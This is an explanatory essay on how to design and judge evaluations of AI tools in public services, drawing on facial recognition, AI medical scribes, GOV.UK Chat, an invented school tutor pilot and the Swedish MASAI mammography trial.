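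Later tests found a much more accurate system. The *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, published in 2023 by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, mixed volunteers into crowds. At the setting the police used, the software recognised 89 per cent of those on the watchlist and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list had 10,000 names. The study found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at that setting, but at looser settings the software wrongly flagged Black people more often.

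Even a good system can give officers mostly false alerts if few wanted people walk past. If the system wrongly flags one in 6,000 faces, a crowd of 60,000 will produce ten false alerts. If ten people in the crowd are on the list, the cameras should find about nine of them, so roughly half of the alerts will be wrong. If only one person in the crowd is on it, more than nine in ten alerts will be wrong, even though the software and its error rate per face are the same.

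The police have since done well on both measures. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts, about one in 300,000. The alerts led to 962 arrests, so at most about 1 per cent of alerts can have been false. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is a reason to keep counting false alerts by group, although ten cases are too few to establish a difference in error rates.

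By 2026 the force had moved from trials to routine use of facial recognition, and had fixed cameras to street furniture in Croydon, in south London. In January the Home Office announced that police forces across England and Wales would have 50 vans equipped with the technology, up from ten. Anyone who objected in 2019 because most matches were wrong now has good reason to reconsider, but the police are also scanning millions of innocent people's faces, more than before, which is what other critics object to.

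### Four tests of a measure

The sponsor and the sceptics can check a measure for these problems before the pilot starts. They should ask how far the sponsor can influence it, whether it would record harm, whether any gain it shows would last once the novelty wears off, and which people the denominator includes.

A sponsor can influence a measure without cheating. The police choose how close a likeness must be before the software raises an alert. A stricter setting produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people, so the number of false alerts means little unless the police also report how many of them were missed. In the invented city, the company that makes the tutor could report how many problems pupils solved on it, but it could raise that number by setting easier problems. The company and the city would find it much harder to raise scores on a test that somebody else writes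 and marks and that covers what all 60 schools teach.

A measure can record harm only if its scale allows negative results. Suppose Copilot saves one official 20 minutes a day and slows another down by 20 minutes, so the true average saving is zero. On the Government Digital Service's scale, the second official could only have answered "none or less than 5 minutes", and the average would have come out at around ten minutes. The scale could easily have allowed negative numbers. Averages can also hide harm, so the city should report how many pupils fell behind, and whether the weakest were among them, as well as how much the typical pupil gained.

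Novelty is harder to deal with, because the only remedy is to wait. During the cross-government trial, overall use of Copilot held steady at about 80 per cent, but use in Outlook had fallen by 10 per cent from its peak by the end. The Department for Business and Trade said that it could not assess long-term effects. The invented city could test its pupils in June and again in September, after a summer without the tutor. If the gain fell from 0.15 to 0.05, with an interval still 0.10 either side, the city could no longer rule out that the tutor made no lasting difference.

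The denominator can change the city's result as much as it changed the police's. Suppose that 30 per cent of pupils in the 30 schools used the tutor as often as the company recommends and scored 0.29 standard deviations above similar pupils in the comparison group. The rest used it less and scored 0.09 above. The average over everyone is then

0.3 × 0.29 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.15

The company could truthfully advertise 0.29 "when used as recommended". But the pupils who used the tutor that much may have been the most diligent, and might have made more progress than the others with any homework. The city would be paying for every pupil, including those who rarely opened the tutor, so 0.15 is the figure to weigh against the price.

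## Comparison groups, sample size and AI that changes during the pilot

The invented city's gain of 0.15 is a difference between two groups of schools, so it depends as much on the 30 schools without the tutor as on the 30 with it. Many sponsors skip the comparison group and survey the same people before and after they get the AI, which is cheaper and upsets nobody. Hospitals often evaluated AI note-taking tools for doctors this way until researchers at two American universities published randomised trials in 2025. The trials' results give some idea of what a comparison group adds.

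### Doctors' notes, before and after

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes, which the doctor then checks. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covered 263 clinicians in six American health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, burnout among those in outpatient clinics had fallen from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reported a fall from 50.6 to 29.4 per cent in 42 days at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

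A sceptic could accept both sets of figures and still doubt that the scribes caused the falls. Some doctors would have felt better a month later anyway, especially if they had signed up during a bad month. Those who disliked the tool may have skipped the second survey. A hospital may also have picked doctors who were likely to be pleased. Sutter Health, in California, selected the 100 clinicians for its own before-and-after study, including clinical leaders and "medical informatics champions", according to *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*.

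Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to keep writing notes as usual (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Over two months, the doctors with Nabla cut the time they spent writing each note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. A before-and-after study would have attributed the whole 41 seconds to Nabla. But the doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. They may have hurried because they knew researchers were timing them, or because the trial ran into the Christmas holidays. Whatever the reason, it probably affected the Nabla doctors too, so the tool itself saved something like 23 seconds a note. The researchers estimated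 the saving at 9.5 per cent, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 17.2 per cent.

DAX did worse, with an estimated saving of 1.7 per cent and an interval from a 9.4 per cent saving to a 5.9 per cent loss. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft had advertised an average saving of five minutes per consultation. The UCLA doctors were spending less than that on a whole note before the pilot, although Microsoft may have been counting other work as well.

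Doctors with either scribe also ended up with burnout scores about 7 per cent better than the comparison group's. The earlier surveys used a different measure, the number of doctors who were burnt out, so nobody can calculate how much of the falls they found would have happened without a scribe. Randomisation also did not stop the UCLA doctors from knowing whether they had a scribe, and those who were glad to get one may have answered the survey more cheerfully.

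The second trial ran for 24 weeks in clinics in two American states. All 66 practitioners eventually got a scribe, but the researchers randomised when each one started, so they could compare those who had a scribe with those still waiting. Practitioners with a scribe scored 0.44 points lower for exhaustion on a five-point scale and spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (interval 10 to 33), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They also seemed to work half an hour less a day outside working hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the most extreme 3 per cent of days.

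So the early surveys were probably right that scribes make doctors feel better, and the advertised time savings were far too high. A later study that included Mass General Brigham compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues who had no scribe. It found only modest time savings, which co-author Rebecca Mishuris said were unlikely to account fully for the change in burnout (Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*). The evidence is still thin. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found 13 studies of how these tools affect workload and burnout, and only two were randomised trials.

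### Compared with what?

A comparison group can mislead if the people in it had different work to do. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) studied a 13-month rollout in an emergency department where doctors decided for themselves when to use the scribe. Their notes took 28 per cent less time when they used it. But they used it for only 11 per cent of eligible patients, mostly people with less serious problems who did not need an interpreter, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. A tenth of the users produced 70 per cent of the AI notes. The researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and between patients, but only for differences that the hospital had recorded.

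It also matters what the AI is compared with. In another emergency department covered by the same review, researchers compared an AI scribe with human note-takers. Doctors spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with the AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A hospital that already has human scribes could sensibly refuse the software, even if a hospital without them could sensibly buy it. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, asks evaluators to record exactly what "business as usual" consists of before the AI is introduced.

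In the invented city, business as usual means ordinary maths lessons. This comparison suits the city, which has to decide whether to buy the tutor, but the union suspects that the visits and training that came with the tutor raised the scores. The city could meet this objection by giving the comparison schools the same number of visits, the same hours of training and some new maths materials without AI. It would then learn less about how the tutor compares with ordinary lessons. With three groups of 20 schools it could answer both questions, and the standard error of each comparison would rise only from 0.05 to 0.06.

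### Why doubters should want a draw

*A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers randomise because they are also trying to satisfy other people, who start from different beliefs. Someone who only had to satisfy themselves would have little reason to randomise, and would do better to pick the schools they expected to learn most from.

In their model, an experimenter runs a trial on N people and then decides whether everybody should get the treatment. Each person's result is either a success or a failure. The experimenter chooses the design that maximises

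λ × (success rate expected on the experimenter's own beliefs) + (1 − λ) × (success rate expected by the most pessimistic member of the audience)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the experimenter's own beliefs count. At λ = 1 the experimenter ignores the audience. As λ falls, the most sceptical listener matters more.

Banerjee and colleagues prove two things about this experimenter. If λ is close enough to 1 and every observation is worth having, the best design is almost always one particular hand-picked allocation. For any lower λ, the best design involves a random draw once the trial is large enough. The proof compares each design with the ideal decision, meaning the one that somebody who knew the truth would make. A hand-picked design always falls short of the ideal by more than (1 − λ)ξ, however many people take part. The term ξ stands for how much a doubter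 could expect to lose because the trial left some combinations of person and treatment untried. A simple random draw falls short by at most 1/√N, which shrinks as the trial grows. Randomising must therefore be better once

N > 1 ÷ ((1 − λ)ξ)²

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the audience with an example in which ξ is 1/8. With that value, an experimenter who gives the audience half the weight should certainly randomise with more than 256 people, and one who gives it a tenth of the weight should certainly randomise with more than 6,400. These thresholds are cautious, so randomising may be better well below them. They also assume that people's results are independent, which isn't true of pupils in the same school, so they don't show whether the city's 60 schools are enough. The model is more useful for explaining why drug companies randomise when they need a regulator's approval, while a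 factory manager testing a new machine just gives it to the best team.

The city's schools illustrate the reasoning behind the result. Suppose the city picks 30 schools by hand to use the tutor, as carefully as it can, and compares them with the other 30. It will never learn how the other 30 would have done with the tutor. A doubter can believe that the tutor would have failed in exactly those schools, and no result can contradict this. If the city shows that the two groups had similar test scores, the doubter can point to differences in headteachers, and then in staff turnover. Choosing the schools by lottery removes this objection, because nobody can know before the draw which schools will go without the tutor.

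The union should agree to the method before the draw, and the city should preferably hold the draw with union officials in the room. Banerjee and colleagues warn that people who go through the list afterwards may well find something wrong with it, since any single draw will be a little uneven somewhere. They are also wary of near-random methods such as alphabetical order, because a sceptic may have a theory about how those bias the groups.

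The city could even give critics some choice by drawing 20 different lists at random and letting the union and the parents' group pick the one they think fairest. Banerjee and colleagues show that this weakens the guarantee to doubters only slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of lists. Going from 10 lists to 60 weakens it by about a third. They suggest drawing no more than 100 lists and no more lists than there are participants. Someone who kept drawing until the groups matched perfectly would in effect be choosing them by hand. They also advise writing down everyone's preferences beforehand, so that statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given result under the same procedure.

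The model assumes that everyone trusts the data, so it can't guide a dispute with a union that thinks the city would announce success whatever happened. It also leaves out people so pessimistic that no evidence would be of any use to them. But it does support spending a first year working out how to use the tutor in five hand-picked schools, because five schools are very few and the city mainly needs to satisfy itself and the teachers that year.

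### How many schools

A draw is fair on average, but with few schools a single draw can easily put the better ones on one side. In a trial that assigns whole schools, half to each group, the standard error is

standard error = √( (4 ÷ J) × [ρ(1 − R_b) + (1 − ρ)(1 − R_w) ÷ n] )

J is the number of schools and n the number of pupils tested in each. ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools rather than between pupils in the same school. R_b and R_w are the shares of the between-school and within-school variation that pupils' earlier scores can explain. The city would have to estimate ρ, R_b and R_w from past tests. In the invented pilot, ρ is 0.15, R_b is 0.8 and R_w is 0.5, and 60 pupils are tested in each of the 60 schools.

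Differences between schools contribute 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.030, and differences between pupils contribute 0.85 × 0.5 ÷ 60 = 0.007. Multiplying their sum, 0.037, by 4/60 and taking the square root gives 0.05, the figure used to calculate the city's interval. The table shows how the interval around a gain of 0.15 changes when the city alters one thing at a time.

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval |
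|---|---|---|
| 60 schools, 60 pupils tested in each | 0.050 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| 60 schools, 120 pupils tested in each | 0.047 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| 120 schools, 60 pupils tested in each | 0.035 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| 60 schools, without using earlier scores | 0.105 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| 6 schools, 60 pupils tested in each | 0.157 | −0.16 to 0.46 |

Testing twice as many pupils in each school would add little precision, because four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from differences between schools. Without last year's scores, the city would need about 265 schools to get the precision it gets from 60 with them, so a sponsor with little money should look for old test results before looking for more schools.

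The city would also have to avoid analysing its 3,600 pupils as if it had randomly assigned each one. That mistake would give an interval of 0.11 to 0.19, less than half as wide as the right one. The mistake is easy to make in a press release, because thousands of pupils sound more impressive than dozens of schools. New York's limit of 50,000 students is a poor guide to how precise its pilots' results will be, because precision depends mostly on how many schools take part and how many similar schools go without the AI.

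The six-school pilot would be close to useless for settling the argument, though it could show whether the tutor crashes on the schools' old laptops. It would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the tutor raised scores by about 0.44, more than twice what the city had hoped for. The sceptic who allowed for effects of up to 0.24 either way raised their best guess to 0.13 after the 60-school pilot. The same gain in six schools would have raised it only to 0.06. Even that overstates the change, because the usual multiplier of 1.96 makes intervals too narrow when there are so few schools.

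### Trials that can survive politics

A trial of the right size can still fail if people object to the comparison group. *A "Politically Robust" Experimental Design for Public Policy Evaluation* (King, Gakidou and colleagues, 2007) gives examples. During the evaluation of a Mexican anti-poverty programme, residents of comparison areas and their state governors persuaded federal officials to let the residents join. In an American experiment on class sizes, about a tenth of the pupils moved to classes of a different size from the one they had been randomly assigned, partly because parents lobbied for it. In Kenya, parents at more than half of the comparison schools in a trial of subsidised meals raised the money to feed the children themselves.

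The Kenyan trial lost much of its comparison group even though the parents broke no rules. Something similar could happen in the invented city, where any pupil with a phone can ask a chatbot for help with maths. If a fifth of the pupils in the comparison schools found help as good as the tutor's, a true gain of 0.19 would show up as 0.15. The evaluator should ask pupils in all 60 schools what AI they use at home.

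King and colleagues think researchers should treat this kind of interference as a normal part of democracy and design their trials to withstand it. They tried to do so when the Mexican government asked them to evaluate Seguro Popular, a health programme meant to reach 50 million uninsured people. Officials first told them that random assignment was impossible. The law entitled all of these people to join, so the government could not refuse cover to individuals by lot. But it could not reach the whole country at once, and junior officials were deciding which areas went first with little attention from politicians. King and colleagues concluded that researchers can always randomise one level below the decisions that politicians care about.

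They divided Mexico into 12,284 areas, each around an existing or planned clinic, and negotiated access to 148 of them in seven states. They sorted these into 74 pairs of similar areas and randomly chose one area in each pair to get the programme early, with a campaign to enrol families and money for better clinics. The other area got nothing extra at first, though its residents could still enrol if they travelled.

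Pairing similar areas can protect a trial when a politician intervenes. If an area drops out of an ordinary randomised trial, the two groups may no longer be comparable. In a paired trial, researchers can drop the area's partner as well, and the remaining pairs are still balanced. This works only if the area left for a reason connected with something the researchers had matched on, such as its poverty. If a governor withdraws an area because the programme is failing there, dropping the pair removes evidence of that failure from the results.

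The city could do the same by matching its 60 schools into 30 pairs before the draw, using earlier scores, size and the share of poor pupils. Losing three pairs would raise the standard error only from 0.050 to 0.052. But if some headteachers stopped using the tutor because their pupils hated it, the evaluator should still test those pupils and count them in the tutor group. King and colleagues counted people this way in Mexico, where only 44 per cent of households in the early areas said they had enrolled, compared with 7 per cent in the others.

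The first results came after ten months and covered 50 of the pairs. King, Gakidou and colleagues (2009), in *Public policy for the poor?*, reported that the programme had reduced the share of households facing catastrophic medical bills, meaning more than 30 per cent of what they had left after buying food. The reduction was 1.9 percentage points, or 23 per cent, with an interval from 0.14 to 3.66 points. They found no effect on health, use of care or spending on medicines, although they had expected some. Ten months may have been too short for these effects to appear.

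A sceptic could reasonably have remained unconvinced by the main result. Matthews's formula gives a scepticism limit of 4.3 points, more than twice the estimated effect, so the finding needed some support from other evidence. A design without pairing would have left even more room for doubt, since King and colleagues estimate that the standard errors could have been up to seven times as large.

President Vicente Fox could serve only one term. His government wanted Seguro Popular to be hard for its successors to abolish, and an independent evaluation was part of that plan. The programme lasted thirteen years after he left office, though nobody can say how much the trial had to do with that. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's government began dismantling it in January 2020, according to *Increase of catastrophic and impoverishing health expenditures in Mexico*. *Why expanding public health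 insurance coverage is not enough* attributes the decision mainly to "ideological and political grounds". Part of the government's case was that the state should guarantee care directly as a right, without making people enrol in an insurance scheme (*Financial protection in flux*), and no trial of medical bills could settle that. But critics also argued that the programme did not protect people financially, which King and colleagues had tested. By then their data were thirteen years old and covered less than a year of the programme.

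### When the AI changes during the pilot

Evidence about AI goes out of date much faster than evidence about health insurance. A company may update its product several times in a school year, and both sides can use this to dismiss a result they dislike. The invented city's tutor succeeded, so the union can say that the version the city tested no longer exists. If it had failed, its supporters could have said that the new version would do better. Such objections are sometimes valid. For example, METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down was out of date within about a year.

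Britain's GOV.UK Chat shows how hard it is to judge a product that changes during testing. The government tested this AI assistant, which answers questions about its services, in two public pilots. More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The share of answers rated accurate rose from 76 per cent in the earliest test to 90 per cent in the latest. The team credits both its own data scientists and advances in the underlying models, but does not say how much each contributed. The team built the assistant to switch to new models, so the 90 per cent figure will also go out of date. It found the latest models more powerful but slower, and an answer now takes 10.7 seconds on average.

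None of the research methods that the Government Digital Service lists included a comparison group. Its conclusion that the assistant saves people time comes largely from what users told it. The figures for people who found it useful (73 per cent) and were satisfied (64 per cent) appear to come from 45 survey answers, though 641 people had access to the version in the GOV.UK app. The team could fairly easily have switched the assistant on for a random half of the app's users who had signed up, and counted how many people in each half then phoned a government helpline.

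The British guidance notes that an AI product often changes during its evaluation, which makes it hard to tell what caused a long-term result. It suggests building flexibility into the evaluation, running quick checks after each change and repeating the full evaluation from time to time. It also asks evaluators to state which model the product used and how.

A sponsor can postpone the problem by getting the company to run one version for the whole pilot. The city would then know exactly what it had tested. The drawbacks are that known faults stay in place, the company may want to retire the old model, and the city will probably be offered a newer version by the time it decides. Keeping one version makes most sense for a pilot of a few months, because over a whole school year the company will probably have to fix something.

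If updates happen, the evaluator should log each one with its date, the model and the instructions that the company gives the model. The instructions matter as much as the model's name. The two tutors in the Turkish experiment ran on the same model, but only one harmed pupils' exam results. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* reports that all its sites used versions 1.0 to 1.1 of a European scribe over about eighteen months. Giving a product's version number is better than giving none, but the number may not change when the company swaps the underlying model.

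### Linking one version to the next

A log records that the tutor changed, but not whether the change mattered. Running the trial again would reliably detect only a large difference between the versions. Suppose the city tested the old version in one trial of 60 schools and the new version in another, each with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error of the difference between the two gains would be 0.07, so the city could detect a difference only if it was bigger than about 0.14, which is nearly the whole gain.

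Repeating a fixed set of tests on each version is much cheaper. The evaluator could write 400 questions of the kind pupils ask, put them to the tutor in September and again after every update, and have teachers mark the replies without knowing which version produced them. The teachers might count mathematical mistakes and replies that give away the answer. If the share of replies giving away the answer rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the difference would be 2.7 times its standard error, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. The company should not see the questions, or it could train the tutor to do well on them.

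This test shows whether the tutor still behaves the same way, and the city has to assume that similar behaviour produces similar learning. That assumption is reasonable for a small update but much weaker if the company replaces the whole model, because the new one might differ in ways nobody thought to test. The sponsor and the critics should agree before the pilot on how large a change in the scores would mean that the trial's result no longer applies.

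The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*, which the Center for Global Development, a research institute, published with the Agency Fund and IDinsight, takes a similar approach for organisations that work in poorer countries. It is meant to help them find out whether an AI tool works as intended, whether people use it and whether it improves their lives. Separating these questions is useful when a product keeps changing, because a sponsor can check within days of an update whether the tool still works and whether people still use it, and keep the expensive trials of outcomes for major changes. In December 2026 the institute added case studies because readers had asked to see how others applied the advice (Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*).

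The Wisconsin researchers who helped to run the second scribe trial did something like this. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes their first phase, which was for setting up the technology and informing the trial's design. Consultant360 reports that they saw no drift in the software's performance during the trial, which gives sceptics at least some evidence that the scribe was the same in the last week as in the first.

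In a staggered rollout, schools start at different times in random order, and at each stage the evaluator compares those that have just started with those still waiting, so new versions of the AI get their own comparison groups. In an invented example from the British guidance, a department gives a random group of civil servants an AI tool for preparing briefing notes. They take 3 hours 15 minutes per note, compared with 4 hours 55 minutes for colleagues without it, and the quality is about the same. The department then adjusts the tool and repeats the whole design with a larger group, so the second result doesn't depend on the first version.

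The invented city could keep the tutor unchanged for the first year and compare 30 schools that use it with 30 that don't. In the second year it could give the new version to 15 of the comparison schools, chosen by lot, while the other 15 wait. The standard error would be about 0.07, so a gain of 0.15 would have an interval of 0.01 to 0.29. That result would not convince many sceptics on its own, but it would add some evidence to the first trial if the new version had also passed the 400-question test.

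Staggering makes it hard to separate the effect of an update from the effect of experience, because teachers in the schools that start first have had more practice with the tutor by the time a new version arrives. If every school eventually gets the tutor, there is also no comparison group at the end. Such a plan suited Seguro Popular, because the Mexican government had already decided to cover the whole country and the trial affected only the order. If the city promised all 60 schools the tutor by a fixed date, it would no longer be running a pilot in Jowell's sense. It could instead promise the waiting schools the tutor only if the first year's results were good enough, and otherwise give them the money for something else.

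## Registering the metrics and the analysis in advance

The city can promise the waiting schools a tutor if the first year's results are "good enough", but the promise means little until the city defines the phrase. If it waits until it has the results, the union will assume that it chose a definition to fit them. Preregistration deals with this suspicion because the sponsor publishes the pilot's planned outcomes, measures and analysis before anyone has seen the data, preferably on a public register that dates each entry and keeps old versions. Medical researchers often use ClinicalTrials.gov, which the American government runs, and the American Economic Association has a register for trials in economics.

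The invented city might register the following.

| Item | What the city registers | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | What pupils know in maths | The city picked whichever result looked best |
| Measure | A test that outsiders write and mark, and that pupils sit without the tutor | The scores include the tutor's help |
| Timing | Second week of June | The city tested when the novelty was at its height |
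| Sample | 60 schools, with 60 pupils in each drawn from September's class lists | The city left out weak pupils or stopped when the figures looked good |
| Exclusions | None, so schools that give up the tutor still count in the tutor group | Failures disappeared from the results |
| Analysis | Difference between the two groups of schools, adjusted for last year's scores | Somebody tried several methods and kept the most flattering |
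| Smallest gain that counts | 0.10 standard deviations | The city would have called any gain a success |

For the last item, the city has to register whether the estimate or the whole interval must be above 0.10. The pilot's estimate, 0.15, is above it, but the lower end of its interval, 0.05, is not. If the city waited until after the result to choose, it would prefer the first rule and the union the second, and both could give respectable reasons.

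### Ten chances of a lucky result

A year in 60 schools produces many numbers besides the maths scores, such as attendance, homework marks and how much pupils enjoy lessons. Suppose that the tutor does nothing at all, and that the evaluator tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

Ordinary 95% intervals are a little stricter, because half of their false alarms point to harm. With them, the chance of a false success is 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome. A sponsor can report only the outcome that worked without lying about anything.

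The simplest remedy is to name one primary outcome and base the verdict on it alone. The evaluator still reports the other nine, but good results on those cannot make up for the tutor failing on the primary one. The verdict then depends heavily on which outcome is chosen, which is a good reason to agree on it with the critics first.

Alternatively, the evaluator can keep several outcomes and demand stronger evidence for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each has to be significant at the 0.5% level, and the chance of any false success falls back to 1 − 0.995^10, or just under 5%. But each gain then has to be larger to count as statistically significant. In the 60-school pilot, a gain of about 0.10 is enough if the city tests one outcome. With five outcomes it needs 0.13, with ten 0.14, and with twenty 0.151, so the gain of 0.15 would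 narrowly fail.

The statistician Sture Holm's method recovers some of the lost power. The evaluator ranks the ten results from strongest to weakest, tests the strongest at 5% divided by ten, the next at 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stops at the first result that fails. Both corrections are stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as scores on two maths tests usually are.

No correction for multiple testing is needed if the tutor must pass every test rather than any one of them. A useless tutor would pass two independent tests, each at the 5% level, only once in 400 attempts. But a useful tutor with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass both only 64% of the time, so a city that agrees to this rule should expect some good tools to fail.

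### When the fear is harm

The parents' group worries that pupils will become worse at maths without the tutor. To answer them, the city needs a non-inferiority test. Reporting "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small enough pilot will nearly always produce that result. In a non-inferiority test, the sponsor sets a margin in advance, which is the largest harm people would tolerate. The AI passes only if the whole 95% interval lies on the safe side of that margin.

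Suppose the parents would accept a loss of up to 0.05 standard deviations on the unaided test. If the evaluator found no difference, with the usual standard error of 0.05, the confidence interval would run from −0.10 to 0.10 and the tutor would fail. For a harmless tutor to have an 80% chance of passing, the city would need about 470 schools. A margin of 0.10 would reduce that to about 120. The 60-school pilot is too small for either margin, and the city should tell the parents so before they agree to rely on it.

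The same margin can also look small in percentage points and large in relative terms. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance in people* describes a British trial that tested whether women who had had surgery for breast cancer could safely have fewer scans. The trial's margin was a drop of 3 percentage points in survival from the disease. If 4 per cent of such women would have died of breast cancer with annual scans, that margin would have allowed 7 per cent to die, an increase of three-quarters.

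### The Swedish breast screening trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the best example so far of an AI trial that fixed such a margin and kept to it. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray, but many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it, and only 172 opted out. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the images that scored up to 9, two read those that scored 10, and all of them could see the scores.

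The obvious fear was that one radiologist would miss cancers that two would have caught. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their primary outcome. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. A hospital would also find it hard to make this number look better than it is, because the cases come from a cancer registry.

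According to the register entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, the trial would succeed if the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher than without it. The researchers would call AI superior only if the rate was lower by a statistically and clinically significant amount.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, explained that the margin balanced interval cancers against radiologists' workload. Given the comparison group's eventual rate, it would have allowed about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. A patient might reasonably reject that trade-off, but she could read about it years before the result. The researchers also published both versions of their protocol and said that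 the second only made the wording clearer.

The primary outcome needed two years of follow-up, so other results came first.

| Published | Result | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women (first 80,000) | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| 2025 | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women (all) | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
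| 2025 | Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer |
| 2026 | Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

A sponsor in a hurry could have stopped at the 2023 paper in the first row, which showed 44 per cent fewer readings. The researchers called the method safe because detection was well above the limit of 3 per 1,000 that they had fixed in advance. But they described detection as "similar" in the two groups because the difference just missed statistical significance, and they noted that they had not measured the time saved. They had also planned this early analysis, which matters because a researcher who publishes secondary results first may be hiding a bad primary one. The protocol of another trial, which used AI to choose women for extra MRI scans, also specified that the secondary results would come first, according to *AI-based selection of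 individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in February 2025 that AI-supported screening had found 29 per cent more cancers (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). But a member of the team told Healio's *Q&A* (2025) that they still needed the interval cancer results before they could "really shout".

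Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The upper end of the interval, 1.18, was just inside the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed the test of not being much worse. The trial did not show that it was better, because the gap between 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

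The publicity blurred this distinction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, without giving a confidence interval. Hall (2026) went further in a trade magazine article, *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, and wrote of "significant decreases". Anyone can check the register to see which threshold the trial met. A trial would need more than a million women to confirm a true fall of 12 per cent, which helps to explain why the researchers planned to rule out harm and treated superiority as a bonus.

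The trial's size mattered as much as the margin. If the trial had enrolled a tenth as many women and found the same rates, the interval would have run from about 0.3 to 2.3. After such a trial, a hospital could have reported no significant difference even though its data would have been compatible with twice as many missed cancers.

### Cancers that might never have mattered

Most of the remaining criticism concerns overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, so the woman goes through unnecessary treatment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives estimates of its frequency in breast screening that range from about 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent, depending on how researchers calculate it. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* warns that AI could make the problem worse even if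 it raised fewer false alarms, because people often judge screening tools by how many cancers they find.

The first MASAI results gave some grounds for this worry. Radiologists using AI found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, compared with 38 in the group without AI. In 2023 Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening, told the Science Media Centre that he would have liked to see the cancers broken down by grade and biological type. He thought a similar mix in both groups would lessen the worry.

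Hernström and colleagues later published that breakdown, and it is mostly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, and none of the increase in the main type of in situ cancer was low-grade. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Cancers of that grade made up 37 per cent of invasive cancers in the AI group and 31 per cent in the other group. An expert panel that discussed the trial in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* still took the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

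Counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, the AI group had 420 cancers and the comparison group had 355, although random assignment had made the groups similar. The 65 extra cancers are probably a mixture of early finds, which would otherwise have turned up at the next screening, and cancers that would never have done any harm. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell how many there are of each. If most were early finds, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers, and fewer advanced ones, than the comparison group at later screenings.

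The trial's other favourable result was higher sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. But finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 per cent.

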